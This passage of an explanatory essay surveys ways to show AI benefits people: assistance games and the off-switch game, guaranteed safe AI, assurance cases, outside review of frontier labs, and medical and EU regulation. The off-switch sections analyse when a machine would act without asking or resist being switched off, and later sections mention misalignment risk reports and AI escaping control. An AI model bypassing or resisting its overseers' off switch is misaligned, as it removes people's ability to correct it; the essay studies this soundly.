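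The prediction would be rough because the curve comes from four weeks of conversation with one model, Llama 3.1. A new model may also differ in ways that matter more, such as retaining what a user told it last year. But the developer could use the prediction to decide which updates need a new trial first, such as one that made the model much more relationship-seeking.

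## Can benefit be proved mathematically?

If a theorem guaranteed that every version of an AI system was beneficial, its developer would not need to retest each new one. Stuart Russell seeks such guarantees through "provably beneficial" AI, meaning machines whose good behaviour follows mathematically from their design. Ong uses a similar phrase but wants evidence about a particular product and the people it affects. So far, researchers have proved theorems of the kind Russell wants only for simplified models of people and machines, which take for granted most of what a developer would have to show about real ones.

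### Russell's three principles

Engineers usually give an AI system a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the "standard model" and considers it a mistake, because people can seldom state what they want completely and correctly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell gives the example of social-media algorithms that pursue clicks, which can do better by manipulating users until their clicks are easier to predict. Russell proposes three principles for a different kind of machine:

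- Its only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
- At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
- Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which includes requests, commands and failures to act as well as choices.

The formal version is the assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ; *θ*), where *s* is the situation, *a*ₕ and *a*ᵣ are the person's and the machine's actions, and *θ* stands for the person's preferences. Only the person knows *θ*. The machine starts with a prior, a probability for each possible *θ*, and updates these probabilities as it observes what the person does. Asking a question or waiting can therefore yield a higher reward than acting at once. Russell reports that, under certain assumptions about the prior, a machine that solves this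 game has non-negative value to the person, which is the closest the programme comes to a theorem about benefit.

### The off-switch game

The programme's best-known result concerns the narrower question of whether a machine would let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to stop them, since it cannot achieve anything once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the objective would remove that reason. In their model, a machine is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person either allow it or press the off switch.

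Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person knows the action's value and allows it only when it is good, deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The machine gains an average of 4 by deferring, because the person prevents the bad outcomes.

For a perfectly rational person, the theorem gives the gain from deferring, compared with the machine's best alternative, as

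Δ = min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] P(*U* < 0)} ≥ 0.

The first quantity in the brackets is the advantage of deferring over switching off (6 in the example), and the second is the advantage of deferring over acting (4). Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, even if the probability of good is 99%.

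But people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.6(1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4*e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*, so deferring is better than acting as long as *e* is below 0.4. That threshold falls as the machine becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if *e* is below |
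|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 1% |

In this example, the machine defers only if it considers the person less likely to be wrong than it is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from deferring is

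Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| P(*C*).

Here *π*′ is how sharply the person's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and P(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The machine has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain and when the person is more discerning. Sometimes it should not defer. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

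The theorem is about what an idealised machine has reason to do. It assumes that the machine already has the person's good as its goal, calculates expected values correctly, and can learn about the person's wishes only through the off switch. It does not show that training a neural network would produce such a machine.

The values in the table are also the machine's own estimates. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to an action being good and correctly estimates that the person errs 5% of the time. It calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it acts. If such actions are in fact good only 10% of the time, acting leaves the person worse off by 8 on average, while deferring would have left them better off by 0.5.

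### When deferring is not the best choice

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) centres its critique on this dependence on the prior. In its example, an assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, and considers every value of the booking to her between −10 and 90 equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and deferring to her has an expected value of 40.5 if her answers are perfectly reliable. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. Her answers might mislead because the line is noisy, or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

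A defender can reply that a machine should ignore unreliable answers, as the car should ignore the toddler. Neth accepts this if the machine's prior is reasonable. But the approach was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and specifying a correct prior over those preferences may be just as hard.

Neth also questions whether real machines would meet the theorem's other assumptions. For example, updating probabilities exactly is computationally intractable in general, and a machine that assigns some probability to updating incorrectly can have reason to refuse free information. Neth concludes that supporters of provable benefit must choose between strong assumptions, which yield interesting guarantees but perhaps about machines that nobody will build, and weak assumptions, which cover more machines but prove little.

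Even a perfectly rational person may not be enough. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider a machine that helps someone delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

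| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the machine runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The user is better off with a machine that sometimes acts without asking, so proving that a machine always defers would not prove that it benefits people most.

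If the machine could tell the user everything it knew, the user could make every decision and earn 2 on average. Garber and colleagues prove that in such cases the machine can always defer without loss. But giving the user more information, or letting the two share a limited amount of it, sometimes makes the best policy less deferential.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives some support to Russell's second principle. It proves that a machine must be uncertain about an imperfectly rational person's preferences if it is to leave its off switch alone. How this depends on the prior remains an open question.

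### Larger games and a limit on guarantees

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the builder had in mind. In tests with a simulated builder trained on human play, the assistant cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 70.8% to 79.8%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help.

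This is good experimental evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but it is not a proof. Benefit was also unusually easy to define. Each correct change to a block earned one point and each incorrect change lost one, so the software could measure exactly how far the building was from the plan.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, do provide a guarantee. Their team, which includes Russell, studied a game of *T* rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, and the machine sees only that action before responding. The researchers measured the shortfall

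*α* × (total reward of the best fixed pair of strategies) − (total reward earned),

with *α* = 1 − 1/2.718…, or about 0.63. Their algorithms keep the shortfall from growing faster than roughly *T*^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Over a long enough game, the pair earns at least about 63% of what the best fixed strategies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different turn out to be the same.

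The guarantee holds only if the person also follows a prescribed algorithm, which few people would do. Its baseline is the best possible teamwork rather than what the person would achieve alone. If someone could earn 80 points alone and 100 with ideal help, an assistant that guarantees 63 could still leave them worse off, although the actual score might be much higher.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A broader programme tries to prove things about systems that act in the real world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose co-authors also include Russell, call for three components:

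- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT's safety for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but as engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

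The approach is most promising for narrow properties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and machines that provably refuse a login without the right credentials. The developer of interview software might prove that its program deletes every recording after 30 days. That would settle one question about harm to applicants' privacy, provided the hardware behaved as the proof assumed. Attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

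Proofs about whole systems are much harder, because a proof is only as good as its world model and specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, that minimum is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

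In the review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe, since errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler, symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. Researchers can already measure how much error some of these simplifications introduce. That should help with robots in well-understood surroundings, but the error would be harder to measure in a model of how people respond to advice.

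Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Finally, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

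The last reply is the most convincing, because outsiders can challenge an assumption once someone has written it down. The second is weaker, because a machine might predict people well without producing a model that anyone could inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable. They suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour and checking the system against all of it. But if the range includes every way a person might react to a chatbot's advice, hardly any advice will pass the check.

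To prove benefit, a developer would have to specify benefit as well as harm. A chatbot that refuses to answer any question never gives harmful advice, so it could be provably safe without benefiting anyone. For general-purpose assistants, Dalrymple and colleagues cite London and Heidari's work as a source of broad definitions of harm. A verifier that used London and Heidari's model would need the same measurements of people's values and options that make the model so hard to apply.

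### Why better theorem-provers are not enough

In 2024, producing the proofs was a major obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues noted that verifying even fairly simple properties of software required highly specialised labour, and hoped AI would automate it. AI systems now produce computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures, so this obstacle is shrinking quickly.

A mathematical conjecture is already a precise statement, however, and the proof checker confirms only that it follows from the axioms. "This interview software benefits applicants" is not precise. To make it so, someone would have to write something like

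E_*M*[*W*(with the software)] − E_*M*[*W*(with a recruiter)] > 0,

where *W* measures applicants' well-being and E_*M* is the average according to *M*, a model of how applicants and employers behave. Choosing *W* means choosing between rival theories of benefit, and no proof can make that choice for the developer. *M* needs facts that are not in any axioms, such as how often employers overrule the scores and what rejected applicants do next.

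In the British trial of medical chatbots, simulated patients did far better than real participants, which shows how badly a model of people can fail. A developer could have proved that the chatbots would help anyone who behaved like the simulated patients, but even a flawless proof could have misled the developer about real people. A more powerful theorem-prover would not have corrected the mistaken assumption about how patients behave.

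AI can help with the specification too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose and criticise specifications, or to find cases where two specifications give different results. A developer could show such cases to applicants and ask which result they prefer. People would still have to choose between the specifications, but their choice would be better informed.

### Preferences that conflict or change

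*Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) argues that the goal of "beneficial" AI commits researchers to a disputed ethics, in which they judge AI by its consequences and seek the greatest good for the greatest number. Roff adds that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward, introduces a crude utilitarianism that judges each act by the pleasure it brings. Roff thinks this explains why engineers keep meeting old philosophical problems. For example, a system that finds an unintended way to collect its reward resembles a person who chooses Nozick's experience machine over real life.

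Roff argues that learning the objective from people does not remove the difficulty, because facts about what people want do not establish what anyone ought to do. Roff imagines a misanthrope who secretly enjoys pinching people. A machine that learned this preference perfectly should still not make plans to satisfy it, so it would also need a way to decide which preferences should count.

Roff overstates the link with pleasure, because a programmer can also reward a machine for keeping promises or obeying rules. The objection to maximising is stronger, and it applies directly to Russell's first principle. Guaranteed safe AI partly avoids this objection, because Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications that a system could satisfy completely, so that it does not keep maximising.

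In his essays, Russell acknowledges many of the difficulties Roff raises, though not in reply to Roff, and treats them as open research problems. One is how a machine should act when its decisions affect several people, some of whom may have evil preferences or want mainly to have more than others. Another is that preferences change. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two, and warns that it might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

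The newer mathematics does not yet solve the problem of an assistant whose actions change what a person wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences vary from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins. They prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they would if the assistant influenced them.

Conflicting preferences matter most for the people Ong wants to protect. In the off-switch game, the person who holds the switch also receives the benefit or harm, but in hiring, the employer holds the switch and the applicant bears much of the harm. If an action were worth +10 to the employer and −10 to the applicant, a machine that served the employer and always deferred to it would follow the theorem exactly and harm the applicant every time. To protect the applicant, the designer would have to include the applicant's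 preferences in the reward and decide how to weigh them against the employer's, which is the question Ong left open.

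## How can the evidence be set out so that others can check it?

A developer trying to prove that a system helps people may have accuracy tests, a trial, user surveys and perhaps a theorem about one component. Readers need to know how this evidence supports that claim. Safety engineers have long faced the same problem with aircraft and oil platforms, and they often deal with it by writing an assurance case.

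An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property, usually safety, in a particular setting. Britain's offshore oil industry formally adopted them after the public inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform. The author starts with a top claim, such as "this platform is acceptably safe to operate", and keeps dividing it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The author also explains why the smaller claims together support the top claim, and states the assumptions and any remaining doubts. Many engineers draw the result as a tree, using a notation that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s.

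Splitting the main claim into sub-claims shows how quickly doubts add up. If the main claim depends on four sub-claims and a reader is 90% sure of each, the reader can be only about 66% sure that all four are true (0.9⁴), if the sub-claims are independent. If they are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

### PRAISE

In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) extended the method from safety to ethics. The top claim in their template, PRAISE, is that using a system for its intended purpose in its intended setting will be ethically acceptable. They consider the use acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. An objection is reasonable if a person would still raise it when they, like everyone else, were looking for terms that all could accept.

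A developer fills in the template in this order:

1. **Beneficence.** List the groups that benefit and what each one gains. For each benefit, establish what kind it is, how likely it is and how much it matters to that group, then keep monitoring it while the system is in use.
2. **Non-maleficence.** Do the same for risks, with severity in place of importance.
3. **Respect for autonomy.** Show that the system does not unduly nudge people or deceive them, that it responds to the things they would consider relevant, and that they can consent to it and stop it.
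4. **Justice.** Bring the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy together, and decide whether their distribution is fair.

Transparency supports every step, because readers need information that is true, relevant, understandable and sufficient.

Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary robo-taxi service. Passengers might get around more easily, residents might breathe cleaner air, and the operator would make money. Because the developer must list these groups separately, it cannot claim that the service "benefits the city" when most of the gain goes to the operator. The developer also needs evidence that each benefit is likely. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's rule that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

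In PRAISE, the operator's profit counts as a benefit, whereas Ong counts only what happens to the Emoter. PRAISE relies on the justice step to stop the profit from outweighing everyone else's losses. No group may bear only risks, and anyone who bears a risk for a minimal benefit must be compensated. A taxi driver who loses work to the robo-taxis would therefore need retraining or some other compensation. If the developer cannot fix such a problem, it should not deploy the system.

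The developer must then check that the system will not entrench inequalities, for instance by being hard for disabled passengers to use. Finally, a mixed team meets the affected groups or their representatives. They compare their intuitions with ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise to accept it. Residents might agree to the taxis on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if the air gets worse.

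The result depends on how the developer divides people into groups. In the earlier invented example, interview software helped 900 applicants slightly and harmed 100 badly. If the developer lists "applicants" as one group, that group receives benefits as well as risks, and the software might pass the first check. If the developer lists the 100 separately, they bear only losses and the software fails. PRAISE also does not require the developer to state a baseline for each benefit. A robo-taxi might improve mobility compared with walking but not compared with the bus it replaces. Porter and colleagues expect baseline data to be scarce.

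### The trial on Dora

In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) tried PRAISE on Dora, an automated voice assistant that calls patients of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Dora's best-studied use is checking on people after cataract surgery and identifying those who need to speak to a clinician. Over four workshops, the team listed benefits for four groups.

| Group | Main benefits claimed | Evidence |
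|---|---|---|
| Patients | Safe, consistent care; convenience; no travel costs | Dora flagged 94% of the patients an ophthalmologist would have flagged and cleared 86% of the others; 56% of surveyed patients scored it 9 or 10 out of 10 |
| Clinicians | Less repetitive work, more time for skilled work | Uncertain, because it depends on the workplace |
| Hospitals | Lower costs, more capacity | About £2,550 saved in a comparison of 92 Dora follow-ups with 97 standard ones |
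| Developer | Profit and reputation | 12 NHS trusts had commissioned Dora |

The evidence for convenience is fairly direct, since researchers asked patients about it. The evidence for better health is weaker, because agreement with an ophthalmologist measures Dora's accuracy rather than patients' health. Kaas and colleagues noticed this gap when they reviewed their claims, which assumed that patients would be healthier because Dora is consistent. They also had still to explore how Dora's safety compares with that of calls made by humans, so the case had no baseline for its most important benefit.

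The evidence on capacity also needs care, because the success rate depends on which patients are counted. In one review, Dora called 1,015 patients, and 742 completed the call. Of these, 445 no longer needed an appointment with a clinician, which is 60% of those who completed the call but about 44% of everyone called.

The most useful discovery was that fewer routine calls might harm clinicians, who the team had assumed would benefit. Clinicians left with only the difficult cases might burn out sooner, and trainees would get less practice. Clinicians might also take the blame for errors by a system they had not chosen and could not easily interrupt, since Dora can call 80 patients at once. The team suggested that hospitals clarify who is responsible for what. It also suggested letting patients choose a human caller and giving them a number to ring with concerns.

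Kaas and colleagues found it hard to compare unlike things, such as a patient's health and a clinician's professional skills, because no common scale covers both. They also could not settle when a limit on autonomy becomes "undue". Clinicians rarely approve hospital procedures individually, so Dora might not limit their autonomy more than usual.

Three of the six authors worked for Ufonia, the company that makes Dora. The team planned to include patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators later, and called its findings interim. The study is good evidence that PRAISE can draw attention to problems a developer might overlook, even when the developer's own staff take part. But the people most likely to object had not yet joined the discussion, so the study is weak evidence that nobody could reasonably object to Dora.

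### A case for a classroom attention monitor

An invented example shows how the form can expose missing evidence. A company sells schools a camera system that alerts the teacher when a pupil seems to have stopped paying attention. The company's top claim is that pupils in one school's mathematics classes are better off with the monitor than they would be without it. The case assumes that teachers have time to respond to the alerts.

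| Sub-claim | Evidence | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects when pupils look away | It agreed with trained observers on 95% of clips from the school | Few clips showed pupils with glasses |
| Pupils who look away for long are usually not attending | When asked at once, 70% said they were thinking of something else | Some pupils may not admit it |
| Teachers respond by helping the pupil | Observers saw them do so after 60% of alerts | Teachers knew that someone was watching |
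| **Pupils learn more as a result (the case fails here)** | 85% of teachers said lessons felt more productive | Nobody compared pupils' learning with and without the monitor |
| The gain outweighs the stress and loss of privacy | The school deletes recordings daily and bans their use for punishment | Nobody has measured the gain or the stress |

The evidence for the first three sub-claims is imperfect but relevant. The fourth rests on teachers' impressions, which are a proxy measure. Lessons may feel productive because pupils look at the board more, and a teacher who stops to help one pupil may interrupt the other 29. Improving the company's camera from 95% to 99% agreement would not strengthen this part of the case.

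To fix this, the company could randomly choose which classes receive alerts for a term, then give every class the same test with the monitor off. It should also publish separate results for pupils with attention deficits, who would probably set off more alerts. If these pupils got more reprimands but learned no more, the monitor would only have harmed them, and it would fail PRAISE's justice step even if the average pupil benefited.

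The monitor may still be useful, but the case shows a head teacher which question to ask before buying it. That question would be much harder to see in a brochure that advertised 95% accuracy and 85% teacher approval.

### Who should judge the case?

The weakness of an assurance case is that its author usually chooses the evidence. Suppose the company had run three pilot studies and pupils' marks rose in only one. It could cite only that one in support of the fourth sub-claim, and every statement in the case would still be true. Readers cannot easily see what the author left out. The company should therefore list every study it started, including any it abandoned. It should also let critics add their doubts to the document, where it must answer them.

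Ong proposes outside scientific review, boards with rotating members, and critics inside the company. These would work best together. Internal critics can find unpublished pilot studies, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Outside scientists are freer to object, but may see only what the company gives them. Rotating board members are less likely to grow too close to the company, though each new member has to learn how the system works.

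Judging benefit also takes more than scientific expertise. A psychologist can assess whether looking away indicates inattention, but pupils know better what it is like to be watched all day. Porter and colleagues want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented when the team weighs benefits and risks, with an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on course. They warn that the discussion could otherwise become "a forum to prioritise dominant interests".

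Developers of the most advanced AI models are now experimenting with outside review, but the reviewers' independence is already disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the evaluation group METR is too close to Anthropic to be a check on it, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups, including METR, and sets out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Although OpenAI chose all four groups, using several should help because they are less likely to all miss or excuse the same fault.

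Secrecy is harder to solve. Anthropic gave METR access to non-public evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but the public cannot check METR's reading of the evidence and has to trust it.

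### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

If a case is divided into separate claims, a reviewer can accept some and reject others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, into eight main claims, two of them with sub-claims, and then lists limitations. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. A separate claim is that the expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low.

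Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

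These judgments are consistent, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is poor. A school inspector might believe that pupils with the attention monitor are learning well, but credit their teacher rather than the monitor. The reason a conclusion is true matters when circumstances change. The pupils might do badly if the teacher left, and a model that is safe mainly because its abilities are limited may stop being safe when its developer makes it more capable.

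Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions.

A clear structure also cannot make up for a lack of good measurements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The missing evidence about the classroom monitor is easier to get, because researchers already know how to test whether pupils have learned mathematics.

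In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning on the company's most advanced models. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release.

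In a safety case, a developer such as OpenAI argues that the risk from a model is acceptable. To argue that the model is beneficial, the developer would also have to say who gains from it, how much, and compared with what. A developer could correctly argue in a safety case that an AI tutor would not escape the developer's control or help anyone build a weapon, even if pupils who used the tutor learned less mathematics than they would have from a textbook.

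## Should developers have to prove benefit before release?

Developers should have to prove benefit before release when a mistake could do serious harm and the people affected cannot refuse the system. For most other products, such a rule would do more harm than good, and it would be better to let the developer sell the product but require evidence of benefit by a deadline. Few existing laws require such evidence, either before release or by a later deadline. In the United States, a company can sell interview software without showing that any applicant has benefited from it.

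### What the law requires now

Medicines face the strictest rules, which *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) traces to a series of disasters. A US law of 1906 covered only purity and labelling. In 1937, a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting antifreeze, and sold it without testing it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, most of them children. The next year, Congress authorised the FDA to review new drugs before sale. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide, Congress tightened the law again in 1962. Manufacturers have since had to show through well-controlled studies that a drug is effective as well as safe.

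Thalidomide is better evidence for reviewing safety before release than for the 1962 rule requiring proof of benefit. The FDA had already kept the drug off the general US market by delaying it for a year under the older law. Testing whether it helped people sleep would probably not have revealed the birth defects.

Most medical devices take an easier route. Their manufacturers show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, meaning that it has the same intended use and that any new technology raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. Most AI devices have reached the US market this way. A company whose software flags suspected strokes can compare its accuracy with that of a rival's product. The new software can then reach the market even if nobody has shown that either product helps patients. This helps explain why so few AI devices have had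 trials that measured patients' health. Marks's *Automating FDA Regulation* describes critics who say that, even for drugs, the FDA accepts weaker evidence in its faster pathways and puts off much of the checking until after release.

Germany comes closest to Ong's principle. Since 2020, its public health insurers have paid for apps that doctors prescribe if the developer proves a "positive effect on care". This can be a medical benefit or another improvement in care that matters to patients. Not all of these apps use AI. If a low-risk app lacks proof, the regulator can list it provisionally for 12 months, or 24 at most. Apps in a higher risk class, IIb, need proof from the start.

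The insurers' national association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), counted what had happened to all 74 listed apps by the end of 2025.

| Status of the app | Number |
|---|---|
| Listed with proof from the start | 14 |
| Listed provisionally and later confirmed | 34 |
| Listed provisionally and still on trial | 10 |
| Listed provisionally and later removed | 16 |

Of the 50 provisional apps whose trial period had ended, about a third had failed to prove a benefit. Some of these may have helped people in ways their studies were too small to detect. Ordinary health apps might do worse, because the listed apps were a selected group. More than 200 developers had applied by December 2024, according to Germany's health ministry, and only 56 apps were on the list then.

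The rule seems to produce evidence. The app makers' association, Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, reports in its *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) that developers have submitted randomised trials for all the permanently listed apps. This contrasts sharply with American AI devices, although a trial that satisfies the regulator can still be small or short.

The insurers nevertheless want to abolish provisional listing, because they have to pay for apps that haven't yet been shown to work. A developer sets its own price for the first year. In 2025 these prices averaged €544, compared with €227 for those negotiated with insurers. Insurers can reclaim some of the difference, but not from a company that has gone bankrupt. Some apps also stayed on trial for longer than 24 months because their developers went to court. The medical technology association BVMed calls the insurers' conclusions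 one-sided and says that some of the requirements are opaque or very demanding. Both groups have money at stake. But the insurers' complaint is mainly about price, and Germany could fix that by paying less for unproven apps while keeping the deadline.

### The EU's risk rules and its ban on reading emotions

The EU's AI Act regulates risk and contains no general duty to show that the people affected will benefit. Developers of "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring, must manage risks, document the system, govern their data properly, make human oversight possible, and meet standards of accuracy and security. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, an amendment has postponed most of these requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

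The ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools has applied since February 2025. It covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, but not software that analyses only the text of an email. A call centre may not use such a system to monitor its staff's emotions, but may use one on its customers, subject to the high-risk rules. The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow and, under the Commission's guidelines, do not cover general monitoring of stress at work. Ong's imaginary school, which installs software to detect whether pupils are engaged, would probably be breaking the law.

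Under a ban, no evidence of benefit is enough to allow release. Even if an excellent trial showed that a developer's software helped pupils learn, the developer still could not sell it to schools. The ban is defensible while the science is so weak and pupils have so little power to refuse, but it gives developers less reason to find out whether any version works. The Act partly allows for this by requiring the Commission to consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs to change.

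### Advertising

US law requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they publish it. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission used this rule against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the Commission, independent tests found that the detector was right only 53% of the time on general writing. The company had built it on a model trained mainly for academic text. Workado agreed to an order that bars such claims unless it has reliable evidence for them.

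The rule is useful because it makes the company produce the evidence and needs no new agency. But it covers only what a company chooses to claim. A detector that really was 98% accurate would still wrongly accuse some students of cheating, and the rule would not oblige its developer to find out what happened to them. A cautious company could also stop promising benefits and advertise only that its software "analyses 40 facial movements".

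### Why the developer?

The developer chooses the design, has the best access to the system and earns money from it. The people affected often have none of the relevant evidence, and sometimes that evidence does not exist. A rejected job applicant cannot prove that they would have done the work well, because they never got the chance, so a law that made applicants prove harm would rarely help them.

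*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) describes the case of Eric Loomis, who was charged in Wisconsin in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge consulted a risk score whose method was a trade secret, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing partly that he had a right to an individual sentence. The state's supreme court replied that he could have checked and corrected the information about himself that went into the score. But he could not check how the software had weighed that information, or whether the software suited someone like him.

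Cen and Raghavan argue that nobody should presume a rule suits a particular person just because it is accurate on average. Before using software to make a decision that harms someone, a decision-maker would have to consider how serious the harm is, how much relevant information the software has about the person, and how uncertain the prediction remains. More information reduces only some of that uncertainty. A student's future grades, for example, depend partly on friends they have not yet met. The more serious the harm, the more certain the decision-maker would have to be.

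A person can invoke this right without proving that the decision was mistaken. If a court sentenced people by tossing a coin, some sentences would be correct, but the method would still be unacceptable. Cen and Raghavan also suggest a procedure for challenges, in which the affected person would first show that the decision-maker had neglected one of the three considerations. The decision-maker could answer that doing better would take too many resources or harm other people too much, and the person could then propose a workable alternative.

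The proposal works better in a courtroom than in hiring. A judge who is unsure can choose the less harmful sentence, but an employer with one vacancy and 50 applicants will disappoint 49 of them whoever it hires. Telling the employer to avoid harm when uncertain therefore gives it little guidance.

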